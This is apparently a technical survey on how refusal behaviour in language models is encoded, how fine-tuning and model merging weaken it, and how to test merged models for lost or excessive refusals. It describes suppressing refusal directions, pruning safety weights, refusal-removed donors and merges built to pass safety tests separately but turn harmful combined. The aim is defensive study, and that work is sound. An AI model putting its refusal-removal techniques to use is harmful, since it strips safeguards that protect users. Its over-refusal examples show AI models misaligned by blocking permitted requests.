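Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction associated with refusal in the activations of 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. For each model, they subtracted the average activations on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. Adding the resulting direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. When the team suppressed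 the direction, the models answered many harmful requests that they had refused before, while their scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed. Refusal in these models seems to depend heavily on a single direction that has little effect on their other abilities.

The effect of suppressing the refusal direction varies between model families. With the direction suppressed and the default system prompts (a developer's standing instructions) in place, three Qwen models answered 78% to 84% of the harmful prompts in one benchmark, but three Llama-2 models answered only 4% to 23%. Arditi and colleagues could not fully explain the difference. They describe their work as showing that such a direction exists, and caution that it may stand for something like "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

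But models also refuse for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models of roughly 7 to 9 billion weights, including refusals of crime and hate speech, of requests too vague to answer, and of tasks that a language model can't do. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, which means angles of about 53 to 66 degrees. The directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for refusals of vague or impossible requests.

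Adding any of the 11 directions nevertheless had almost the same effect. Gemma-2-9B refused at least 92% of the harmful prompts and at least 93% of the harmless ones. The wording of the refusals varied with the direction, from moral disapproval to brief confusion to a reminder that the model is not human. But with the safety direction suppressed, the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were vague, incomplete or beyond their abilities.

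Joad and colleagues explain both results with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features, few of them active at once. They found a small core of features that recurs across the kinds of refusal, and other features specific to one or a few kinds. This revises the single-direction account without overturning it, because the many directions share a large common component. A merged model could therefore still refuse the harmful prompts in a test but have become more willing to invent an answer to an impossible question, or the reverse.

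Pretrained models may already contain much of the mechanism for refusal. Joad and colleagues cite a 2024 report by Kissane and others, who found that pretrained models refuse some requests and that refusal directions from aligned models also work in them. The experiment with forced openings suggests something similar. If alignment mainly strengthens a mechanism that already exists after pretraining, models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model may share a refusal direction, which should help refusals survive merging. This is only an inference, because neither the direction experiments nor the forced openings involved merged models.

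### A small share of the weights

*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much each weight in the 7- and 13-billion-weight Llama-2 chat models matters for refusing harmful instructions and for answering ordinary ones. Weights that were important only for refusing made up less than 3% of the total. Removing them raised the harmful-response rate from 0 to over 90%, while the smaller model's average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally.

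The 3% includes only the safety weights that the team could separate from general ability, and some of the other 97% also matter for safety. Many of the weights that mattered most for refusing were also essential for everything else. Removing them cut accuracy to about 35% and eliminated the model's refusals. This makes sense, because recognizing a request as harmful requires understanding it. Wei and colleagues found less overlap between safety and general ability in the MLP layers than in the attention layers, which fits the transplant experiments in *Localizing Safety Alignment*.

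Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, found a similar concentration in six newer Llama and Gemma models. They searched the output weights of the MLP layers for those that most influence whether a model refuses. The weights they selected, typically under 5% of the model, lay mostly in the early and final layers and were largely the same across categories of harm.

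Kasliwal and colleagues then tested the selection by training only the selected weights to refuse more. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, refusals of crime-related requests rose from 42.2% to 83.6%, and refusals of harmless requests from 1.2% to 2.6%. Training the MLP output weights without this selection raised refusals of crime-related requests to 86.0%, but it also raised refusals of harmless ones to 15.4%. The location of a change clearly matters, but the small share of weights selected is partly a product of the method, because the fraction was fixed in advance. The approach also worked unevenly, and the edited Gemma-3-12B refused only 14.2% of harmful requests about health.

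### Why harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

Qi and others first reported in 2023, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, that an aligned model can become less safe when someone fine-tunes it on ordinary data with no harmful intent. The 2024 paper on shallow alignment measured this effect for three common tasks and offered an explanation. The table below gives the harmful-response rates on HEx-PHI. The middle column is for training with warm-up, the standard practice of gradually raising the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) at the start, here over the first ten steps.

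| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-2-7B-Chat, with warm-up | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | – | 1.8% |
| Summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.9% | 2.9% |

Qi and colleagues attribute the loss of alignment to the opening words of responses. An aligned model has learned to begin helpful answers with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas an answer in a database dataset begins with the query itself. The model gives that opening a very low probability, so the training loss on the first tokens is large, and so are the first weight adjustments. These adjustments are meant to change how the model begins a database query, but they may also disturb how it begins a refusal.

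The timing fits this explanation. Llama's harmful-response rate was already 13.6% after ten steps of training on database queries, and it was 14.9% after more than 600. For summaries, the rates were 22.1% and 25.5%. The warm-up results also fit, since smaller early steps prevented most of the damage without lowering the summarization score. Qi and colleagues present the explanation as a hypothesis. They trained Gemma at a quarter of Llama's learning rate, so the table can't show that Gemma is inherently more resistant. It does show that two donors trained on the same data can differ greatly in safety because of a setting that their uploaders may never have recorded.

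They also tested a training objective that limits how far the model may move from the aligned model, with the tightest limits on the first five tokens. With warm-up, this objective kept the harmful-response rate at 3.2% after training on summaries or database queries and 2.0% after training on mathematics. Warm-up alone did almost as well on these harmless datasets. Without warm-up, the objective hardly helped for summaries, leaving the rate at 23.1%.

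Protecting the safety-critical weights seems less effective. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions, while freezing the weights that mattered most for refusals. With nothing frozen, the harmful-response rate was 53% after training on ten examples and 94% after 100. With about two thirds of the weights frozen, the rates were still 23% and 89%. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original mechanism. Their test counted any answer without a typical refusal phrase as harmful, so the absolute rates are probably too high, but they used the same test with and without freezing.

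Newer models also lose refusals in this way. In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both released in 2024, to sort news articles by topic. Afterwards, Qwen refused 9% of the harmful instructions in AdvBench and Llama refused 4%. Each refused about half of the prompts in HarmfulQA, another harmful set. After training to classify questions from Yahoo Answers, Qwen refused 20% of the AdvBench instructions and Llama refused 4%. Without such training, the same two models answered no more than a fifth of the harmful prompts in Ma and colleagues' test. The prompts differ, but a gap this large suggests that the models had lost most of their refusals.

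A classifier can have a low refusal rate without giving harmful help on every prompt it doesn't refuse. For example, a model trained to reply with a news topic may answer a request for a phishing email with the word "Business", which is not a refusal but is useless to a criminal. The distinction matters in a merge because the starting model can supply the ability to write a full answer while the donor's changes weaken the tendency to refuse.

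### What this means for a merge

A person who merges an aligned model with a donor is therefore often adding a model that has already lost some of its alignment. Zhou and colleagues write the weight changes from fine-tuning an aligned model, which are the donor's task vector, as a sum:

δ = τ(task) − τ(safe) + τ(other)

The first term is the change that improves the task, the second is a loss in the direction of safety, and the third is everything else. The formula is a way of thinking about the task vector, not a measurement of its parts. At λ = 0.5, a plain merge adds half of the new skill's weight change and half of the safety loss, and a smaller λ reduces both together.

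A donor fine-tuned directly from a pretrained model had no alignment to lose, so its task vector relative to the pretrained model contains no loss of alignment. Its training may still have taught it to begin every answer by complying with the prompt.

Halving a weight change need not halve its effect on behavior. If refusals depend mainly on the opening tokens, the effect depends on how strongly the aligned model preferred to refuse. Suppose the model starts a refusal with a probability of 95%, and a merge halves the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of refusing and not refusing. The probability of a refusal falls to 81%. If it was originally 99.9%, the same halving leaves it at 97%. Merging may not change log-odds in proportion to λ, but the example shows why the same kind of merge might preserve one model's refusals and damage another's. When alignment is shallow,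 an answer that doesn't open with a refusal is likely to continue harmfully.

The refusal direction is harder to apply to merging, because it is a direction in the activations, while a merge adds numbers to the weights. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, and r is the refusal direction. The layer's contribution to refusal is then r · (Wx). Adding a donor's change Δ to the matrix makes this

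r · (Wx) + λ r · (Δx)

The size of a task vector Δ is a poor predictor of its effect on refusals. A large Δ can leave refusals unchanged if its effect on harmful prompts is perpendicular to the refusal direction r, and a small one can weaken them substantially if it points against r. The formula is also a simplification, because a merge changes the earlier layers that produce x and may shift r itself.

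The sparsity of the safety weights doesn't settle whether refusals survive a merge either. If refusals depend on a few percent of the weights, a donor that mostly changes other weights might leave them intact. But in a model with seven billion weights, a few percent is still around 200 million, and full fine-tuning usually changes nearly all of them slightly. A moderate change concentrated in those weights could also do more harm to refusals than the same amount of change spread over the whole model. The freezing experiment suggests that fine-tuning can bypass refusal weights without changing them. If so, the donor's changes to other weights may do the same after a merge.

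## Combining weights: the merging methods and their arithmetic

The usual methods for merging language models are linear averaging, SLERP, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE. How much of the alignment training remains in a merged model depends on the method and on which model each donor's developer started from.

### What the models must have in common

The models need the same architecture, and they need a common ancestor so that the units in each layer stay in the same order. In *Arcee's MergeKit*, Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024) describe methods that reorder the units of separately trained networks before merging them, but write that these methods are not yet as successful or widely used as merging models with a common ancestor.

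The tokenizers should match too. A tokenizer splits text into tokens and gives each one a number, and the model's embedding matrix has a row of weights for every number. Suppose one developer adds a token for the end of the user's turn as number 32,000, and another uses the same number for the start of a tool call. Averaging row 32,000 then mixes the weights of two unrelated tokens.

Chat templates cause a similar problem. A chat template is the pattern of special tokens and line breaks that marks where each turn begins and ends. Changing it can change the weights. Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* documents a function that copies a template from one tokenizer to another, adds any new tokens, updates the token that ends an answer and resizes the embedding matrix. Two models with the same ancestor can therefore have embedding matrices of different sizes. The template may also affect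 refusals, because developers train a model to refuse in conversations that use its own template. If the merged model runs with the donor's template, its refusal training may carry over less well, so it makes sense to test it with the template that users will get.

LoRA donors need one more precaution. If B and A are the two thin matrices of a LoRA, adding the changes from two LoRAs gives B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. If someone adds the thin matrices first and multiplies afterwards, the result is

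(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

The last two terms belong to neither donor. The safe order is to multiply out each LoRA and then merge the full-size changes.

### Why averaging can work at all

Averaging the weights of two good models fine-tuned from the same starting model often produces another good model, because their weights stay close together and tend to lie in one connected region of weight space where the loss is low. Otherwise, the average could easily be a bad model, since a neural network's output is not a linear function of its weights.

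Researchers test this on the straight line between two models, θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂, with α running from 0 to 1. Song and Zheng define the loss barrier as

barrier = max L(θ(α)) − max(L(θ₁), L(θ₂))

where the first maximum is over all the points on the line. If the two models have losses of 1.9 and 2.0 and the highest loss between them is 2.05, the barrier is 0.05. When the barrier is close to zero, every average of the two models does about as well as the worse of them, or better. This property is called linear mode connectivity. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, cite earlier experiments in which networks that shared part of their training had it.

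Someone who cares about refusals could compute the barrier on harmful prompts followed by refusals, as well as on ordinary text.

A low barrier explains why a merged model isn't broken, but not why it can have the skills of both its parents. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) offers a partial explanation. It found that adding two task vectors to a pretrained model produces internal features that are roughly a combination of the features each task vector produces alone, so later layers can use both sets.

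The task vectors also tend to interfere little with each other. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, measured the angles between task vectors for different image-recognition tasks and found most of them close to 90 degrees, which they suspect limits interference. The exceptions were pairs of related tasks, such as reading handwritten digits and reading house numbers.

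In the same experiments, raising the learning rate hurt the merged models more than the individual ones, so a donor can score well by itself and still merge badly. Ilharco and colleagues think this may explain some of their uneven results with language models from Hugging Face, whose training they didn't control.

### Linear averaging and SLERP

Linear averaging multiplies each model's weights by a share and adds them up:

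θ(merged) = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₙθₙ, where the shares sum to 1

If every model comes from the same pretrained weights P, model i is P plus a task vector τᵢ, and the formula becomes

θ(merged) = P + w₁τ₁ + w₂τ₂ + … + wₙτₙ

Averaging keeps P in full and shrinks every task vector. With equal shares, a merge of two models keeps half of each model's changes, and a merge of ten keeps a tenth. This can weaken the merged model's skills. When Yadav and colleagues averaged pairs of language models fine-tuned for different tasks, the merged models lost about 10% of the specialists' accuracy. Models merged with task arithmetic or TIES, which don't force the shares to sum to 1, lost almost none.

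SLERP (spherical linear interpolation) replaces the straight line between two models with an arc. It first finds the angle Ω between their weight vectors:

cos Ω = (θ₁ · θ₂) / (‖θ₁‖ ‖θ₂‖)

θ(merged) = [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] θ₁ + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] θ₂

The setting t runs from 0 to 1 and works like a mixing weight. SLERP follows an arc to preserve length. If two equally long vectors are at right angles, their plain average is only 71% as long as either of them. At t = 0.5, SLERP multiplies each vector by 0.71 instead of 0.5, so the result keeps the full length. The formula takes only two models at a time.

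For models with a recent common ancestor, the angle is usually so small that SLERP and averaging give nearly the same result. At a cosine of 0.9995, the angle is 1.8 degrees and the SLERP coefficients at t = 0.5 are 0.50006 rather than 0.5. MergeKit switches to plain averaging above that cosine. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, found that the cosine between corresponding layers of their two fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B models was always above this threshold, and that the SLERP and linear merges scored within half a percentage point of each other on every test.

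Goddard and colleagues attribute SLERP's success to arcs that often cross a lower loss barrier than straight lines do. That may be true of models that are further apart, but for closely related models the two paths barely differ, so choosing SLERP over averaging is unlikely to affect refusals much.

### Task arithmetic

Task arithmetic adds task vectors to a starting model θ without forcing the shares to sum to 1:

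θ(merged) = θ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

Many people use a separate λ for each donor. Ilharco and colleagues chose λ by testing several values on held-out data. Adding pairs of image-classification task vectors kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average, and adding all eight kept 91.2%.

A negative λ removes a behavior. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model instead lowered the share to 0.8%. The model still predicted ordinary text almost as well as before, with perplexity (lower is better) rising from 16.4 to 16.9. Adding a random vector of the same size changed neither toxicity nor perplexity, so the effect came from the task vector's direction, not its size.

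Suppose we have two task vectors over four parameters, one from training a model to refuse harmful requests and the other from training it in some skill.

- Refusal update: (0.9, −0.8, 0.1, 0.7)
- Skill update: (−0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.1)

With λ = 0.5, task arithmetic adds the average of the two updates, (0.35, −0.25, 0.25, 0.4), to the starting model. The updates have opposite signs at the second position, so they partly cancel. Refusal training lowered that parameter by 0.8, but the merge lowers it by only 0.25.

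### TIES: trim, elect, merge

Yadav and colleagues designed TIES to reduce two kinds of interference. Fine-tuning makes many small changes that barely affect the task but dilute other models' important changes in an average. And where two models move a parameter in opposite directions, averaging weakens both changes. TIES has three steps:

1. Trim. In each task vector, keep the k% of entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.
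2. Elect a sign. At each position, add up the trimmed task vectors. The sign of the total becomes the sign for that position.
3. Merge. At each position, average only the nonzero entries that have the elected sign.

The program then multiplies the result by λ and adds it to the reference model. Keeping the largest half of each update in the four-parameter example gives:

| Step | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
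|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal update, trimmed | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Skill update, trimmed | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Elected sign | + | − | + | none |
| Merged update | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Plain average, for comparison | 0.35 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.4 |

At the second position, where both updates survived trimming, the merge keeps the refusal update's −0.8 in full and discards the skill update's 0.3 because it is smaller. Trimming removes the refusal update's 0.7 at the fourth position because two of that update's other entries were larger, even though the skill update had no opposing change there.

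The result favors refusals here only because the refusal update is larger. If the skill update were four times as large, its entry at the second position would be 1.2, the sum would be 0.4, and the merge would raise that parameter by 1.2 instead of lowering it. Choudhary and colleagues measured a case where one donor's larger changes overrode another's. The person merging can change the outcome by scaling one of the updates before electing the signs.

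Yadav and colleagues recommend keeping the largest 20% of the weight changes and setting λ to 1 when there are no data for tuning. In their tests, keeping only that 20% of a single model's changes barely reduced its accuracy. Merged T5-base models averaged 74.5 on the validation data with every step of the method included, and between 72.0 and 73.1 when any one step was removed. These tests measured skills such as question answering, so they can't show that the small changes TIES discards are unimportant for refusals.

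When there is only one task vector, TIES has no signs to reconcile. *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (2024) used TIES to merge a language model into a vision-language model, which served as the reference, and explains that only trimming and weighted addition remain. The same happens when a single donor is merged into an aligned model that serves as the reference.

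*SimMerge* (2026), which predicts the best merging method from measurements of the models, uses a different "TIES-style" rule, with a fixed size threshold instead of a percentage. The rule blends two values if their signs agree and at least one reaches the threshold, and takes the larger if their signs conflict. With a threshold of 0.35 and equal shares, the two example updates give (0.9, −0.8, 0.25, 0.4), which keeps half of the change that the original method dropped at the fourth position.

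### DARE: drop and rescale

DARE (drop and rescale) modifies a task vector before another method merges it. It independently sets each entry δ to zero with probability p, then divides the remaining entries by 1 − p.

Take the refusal update (0.9, −0.8, 0.1, 0.7) and a drop rate p of 0.5. If chance removes the second and third entries, the program doubles the other two and the result is (1.8, 0, 0, 1.4). Another run might remove the first and fourth and give (0, −1.6, 0.2, 0). Each entry keeps its original value on average, because

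p · 0 + (1 − p) · δ / (1 − p) = δ

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, use this to show that a layer's expected output stays the same. Individual parameters are noisy. At drop rate p, a parameter with original change δ has a standard deviation of |δ| · √(p / (1 − p)), which is three times the size of the change when p is 0.9. But each output of a layer sums thousands of contributions, so much of the noise cancels. After 90% of the task vector of WizardMath-7B, a mathematics model, was dropped and the rest rescaled, the model's internal activations still had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the original ones. Without rescaling, the similarity was about 0.68.

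*A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) disputes part of this explanation and argues that random dropping is only one way to preserve performance. On this view, the edits need to be random with respect to the product of each parameter's change and its gradient (how strongly the loss responds to that parameter), because the sum of those products approximates the effect on the loss.

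DARE changes nothing on average, so if plain task arithmetic weakens refusals, adding DARE should weaken them by a similar amount, plus or minus some noise. Merges made with different random seeds could refuse somewhat different prompts, so it is worth recording the seed and testing the exact merge that people will use.

DARE has a larger effect when combined with TIES. At a drop rate of 0.9, two task vectors both keep an entry at only 1% of positions, so most surviving entries have no counterpart in the other vector and signs rarely conflict. DARE also scales each surviving entry to ten times its original size. The result is close to the sum of the two updates rather than their average, so a given λ produces a stronger merge than with linear averaging.

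The benefits of these refinements are uneven. Yu and colleagues merged WizardMath-13B with WizardLM-13B, a model trained to follow instructions. WizardMath alone solved 64.2% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The task-arithmetic merge solved 66.3%, with or without DARE. The TIES merge solved 15.8%, or 36.2% after DARE. When the merge also included a coding model, TIES reached 62.6%. A more elaborate method can lose most of a skill that simple addition keeps, and presumably could lose most of a model's refusals too.

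The best drop rate varies too. Yu and colleagues could remove 99% of the changes in a 70-billion-weight model, but not in the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions. In tests on Gemma-2-9b, *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic* (2025) got its best results from DARE with a drop rate of only 30%.

DARE also requires that fine-tuning has changed the weights only slightly. Yu and colleagues found that it works when most changes are below about 0.002, which is typical of supervised fine-tuning. In one test, they deliberately measured a model's changes from the wrong ancestor. The model, WizardCoder-Python-13B, is a fine-tune of CodeLlama-13b-Python, which Meta made by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens of code-related data. WizardCoder's weights mostly differ from CodeLlama's by no more than 0.0002, but they often differ from Llama-2-13b's by more than 0.01. When the team used Llama 2 as the reference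 and dropped 10% of the changes, WizardCoder's score on the coding test HumanEval fell from 63.4 to 0.

### How the donor's ancestry affects alignment

The choice of ancestor also determines how much alignment remains after a merge. Let P be the pretrained weights and a the alignment vector, so that the aligned model is P + a. Let s be the change in weights from training a donor model in some skill.

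Suppose the developer trained the donor directly from the pretrained model, so that its weights are P + s. Averaging it with the aligned model, with a share of λ for the donor, gives

(1 − λ)(P + a) + λ(P + s) = P + (1 − λ)a + λs

The merge shrinks the alignment vector because the donor lacks it and so contributes zero to the average. At λ = 0.6, only 40% of the vector remains, even if the donor's training had nothing to do with refusals.

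If the developer instead trained the donor from the aligned model, its weights are P + a + s, and the same average gives

(1 − λ)(P + a) + λ(P + a + s) = P + a + λs

Both models contain the alignment vector a, so it stays at full strength. The merge can still weaken alignment if s points against a, as it may after fine-tuning that erodes refusals.

A two-dimensional example shows the size of the difference. The first coordinate stands for alignment and the second for the skill, with a = (1, 0) and λ = 0.6. The table gives the merged model's position relative to P.

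| Donor trained from | s = (0, 1), no effect on alignment | s = (−0.4, 1), weakens alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.16, 0.6) |
| Aligned model | (1.0, 0.6) | (0.76, 0.6) |

This example shows what happens to the weights, but behavior need not change in proportion. It also assumes that either starting point would lead to the same s, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

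Goddard and colleagues give a real example of a diluted merge. They combined Llama-2-7B-Chat, an aligned model, with Meditron-7B, a version of the pretrained Llama 2 trained further on medical text. The linear merge scored 48.4 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 46.4 for the chat model and 33.1 for Meditron. It also beat both parents on three medical tests. But the team didn't test its refusals, where the formula predicts a loss. The merge that used DARE with TIES did worst of the four merges on all six benchmarks, possibly because Meditron's long additional training produced changes too large for DARE.

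Task arithmetic can avoid the dilution, provided that the person merging subtracts the right model. For a donor trained from the pretrained model, subtracting P gives the task vector s, and adding it to the aligned model gives P + a + λs. Subtracting the aligned model instead gives s − a, and the merge becomes

(P + a) + λ(s − a) = P + (1 − λ)a + λs

This again gives the diluted average. The task vector s − a includes a change that reverses the alignment training, because the donor never had that training.

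Keeping a at full strength puts the merged model, P + a + λs, off the line between the two models, so a low loss barrier between them doesn't ensure that the merged model's loss is low. The donor's developer also trained s to work with the pretrained weights, so s may work less well on top of a.

Many donors fit neither case exactly. Someone may have given the pretrained model their own instruction and safety training, b, along with the skill. Averaging this donor with the aligned model gives P + (1 − λ)a + λb + λs. If b resembles a, most of the alignment should remain, but if b taught the donor to comply with every request, the merged model picks up some of that compliance.

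When a model card doesn't give the ancestry, you can look for it in the weights by subtracting each candidate ancestor from the donor and comparing the sizes of the differences, as in the WizardCoder example. The closest candidate is probably the one the developer started from, though the method can't identify an ancestor that wasn't among the candidates.

### Setting up the merge

In MergeKit, a person describes a merge in a short text file. This one merges a skill donor trained from the pretrained model into an aligned model without diluting the alignment vector:

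```
merge_method: task_arithmetic
base_model: path/to/pretrained-model
models:
  - model: path/to/aligned-model
    parameters:
      weight: 1.0
  - model: path/to/skill-donor
    parameters:
      weight: 0.6
dtype: float32
```

The program subtracts the model under `base_model` from each of the others, multiplies the differences by their weights and adds them to the base model, which gives P + a + 0.6s. If the user instead names the aligned model under `base_model` and lists only the donor, the alignment component falls from 1.0 to 0.4, even though the file looks just as reasonable and the program runs without an error. But if the donor was trained from the aligned model, the aligned model is the right choice for `base_model`.

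With TIES, the choice of reference also determines whether the aligned model's changes are trimmed. If the pretrained model is the reference, those changes go through trimming and sign election like any donor's, and keeping the top 20% discards four fifths of the entries in the alignment vector. The earlier finding that refusals depend on a few percent of the weights doesn't settle whether this matters, because those researchers selected weights by their effect on refusals, while TIES selects them by the size of the change. If the aligned model is the reference, weights keep their aligned values wherever the donor's changes fall below the cut.

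The next decision is whether and how to thin out the task vectors, and how to combine them. In the merging tool from PaddlePaddle, Baidu's open-source deep learning framework, these are separate choices. A user can trim entries by size or drop them at random, then combine the results by linear averaging or by the sign rule from TIES. The tool also offers DELLA, which drops entries at random but is more likely to drop small ones. In MergeKit, the user sets the amount of thinning with `density`, the share of entries to keep, so a DARE drop rate of 0.9 means a density of 0.1.

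Users can set one mixing weight for each donor or vary it by layer, and some search for good values with test data. Arcee AI's *Meet MergeKit v0.1* introduces a method that automates part of this decision. It scores the importance of each difference between two models and copies only those that score above the median plus 1.5 times the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the scores). Leaving most of the starting model's weights unchanged might protect its refusals, but the copied differences could still include some that weaken them.

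MergeKit loads only the weights it needs for each operation, so it can run the merge on a laptop without a GPU. For donors in LoRA form, Hugging Face's PEFT library also includes DARE. The number format matters because the changes are so small. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.00012, which is more than half the size of WizardCoder's typical largest changes. Computing in 32-bit numbers and rounding once at the end avoids adding further errors.

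Finally, the user chooses the tokenizer and chat template. MergeKit's documentation, *Tools for merging pre-trained large language models*, lists a separate setting for each. In the example above, `base_model` is the pretrained model, which may lack the aligned model's special tokens or template, so copying its tokenizer can cause problems. Taking the tokenizer and template from the aligned model keeps the conversation format in which that model learned to refuse.

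## Testing a model's alignment before and after a merge

A merging program reports no error if the merged model stops refusing harmful requests, so whoever makes the merge has to test refusals separately. They also have to test the original models, because the merged model's harmful-response rate means little without the original models' rates for comparison.

### The procedure

1. Choose the system prompt, decoding settings, chat template and number format that users of the merged model will have, and keep them the same throughout.
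2. Test the starting model and every donor on harmful prompts, on harmless prompts that resemble them, and on the skills that the merged model should have.
3. Make the merge and run the same tests on it.
4. Run an adaptive test on the starting model and the merge, with the same method and the same limit on attempts.
5. Read a sample of each model's answers to check the automatic scoring.

Testing the donor models shows where a loss of refusals came from, and a donor's name is a poor substitute for testing it. Ma and colleagues tested six public variants of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with names that describe them as uncensored or as having had their refusals removed. Five answered between 42% and 68% of the harmful prompts. The sixth answered 21%, close to the original model's 20%, although a later version from the same uploader answered 68%.

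A merged model always needs its own safety test, even if the models that went into it passed theirs. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built models that pass safety tests separately but answer most harmful requests after they are merged.

The skill tests catch a broken merge that looks safe only because it refuses everything, but good skill scores are no evidence that the merged model still refuses harmful requests. When Ma and colleagues merged a donor model whose refusals had been removed into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a mixing weight of 0.6, the merged model still solved 80% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, but its harmful-response rate rose from 20% to 46%.

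### Harmless look-alikes

An over-refusal test should use harmless prompts that a model would clearly be wrong to refuse. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) gives a good example from XSTest, a question about how to stab a balloon to make it pop. It contrasts this with a prompt from another test set that asks for help writing something like a phishing email in order to understand the warning signs. Some developers would want their model to refuse that request, so a refusal is weak evidence of over-refusal.

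XSTest has only 250 harmless prompts, and *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) notes that they may be getting easy for the newest models. CoCoNot has 1,306 similar prompts. Using all of them is practical because an over-refusal test needs only one answer per prompt. Each set should include truly harmful prompts as a control, because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the harmless ones. XSTest includes 200 harmful counterparts, and OR-Bench, a larger over-refusal benchmark, includes 600 toxic prompts.

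Choudhary and colleagues made merges that would have looked like a clear success if they had measured only refusals of harmful prompts. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small aligned model from Google, to produce two donors. One learned to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harm, and the other learned to refuse disguised harmful requests. The starting model refused 28.7% of the harmful prompts in their test, and the four merges of the two donors refused between 81% and 85%. But the share of harmless prompts answered fell from 92.9% to between 73% and 81%. Testing the donors would have given a warning, because the refusing donor answered only 73.8% of the harmless prompts. The merges also lost most of the grading donor's skill. They graded at most 12.9% of the medical prompts correctly, compared with 77.0% for that donor and 25% for random guessing.

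### Holding the settings fixed

Small changes in how a tester runs a model can affect test results as much as a merge. Beyer and colleagues ran the same automated prompt search against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under different settings, without retraining the model, using 100 prompts from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The search succeeded on 77% of the prompts with Meta's recommended chat template and a system prompt. It succeeded on 85% with Hugging Face's default template, 71% with 8-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones, and 47% with no system prompt.

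Merging makes this kind of mistake easy, because the program may copy a donor's tokenizer and template into the new model. If the merged model needs a different template from the starting model's, it helps to test the starting model with both. Any difference between those two runs comes from the template, not the merge.

Decoding is the way a program picks each token from the model's probabilities. Most safety tests use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and so gives the same answer every time. Chat services usually sample tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, and Beyer and colleagues cite evidence that models can look safe under greedy decoding but still give harmful answers fairly often when sampled this way. A model that gives harmful help in 5% of attempts has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 20 attempts. Greedy decoding is convenient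 for comparing many candidate merges, but the merge that people will use should be tested with several sampled answers per prompt.

### 120 merges on fixed prompts

The largest controlled test of this kind is SkillSafe-Bench, which Ma and colleagues published in August 2026. They merged two donors, one at a time, into each of three starting models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3). One donor was a mathematics model that they had trained with LoRA, and the other was a public version of the same starting model with refusal removed. They used four merging methods (linear averaging, task arithmetic, TIES, and DARE with TIES) and five mixing weights, which produced 120 merged models. Each model answered 400 HarmBench prompts once. An answer counted as harmful only if two automatic judges, HarmBench's own classifier and Meta's Llama Guard 3, both classed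 it as harmful.

The table gives the harmful-response rates, averaged over the four methods.

| Starting model and donor | Before merging | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | 20% | 17% | 11% | 9% | 10% | 11% |
| Qwen, refusal-removed | 20% | 26% | 33% | 47% | 58% | 61% |
| Llama, mathematics | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 8% |
| Llama, refusal-removed | 17% | 19% | 24% | 30% | 39% | 54% |
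| Mistral, mathematics | 48% | 51% | 61% | 65% | 66% | 65% |
| Mistral, refusal-removed | 48% | 51% | 57% | 60% | 62% | 64% |

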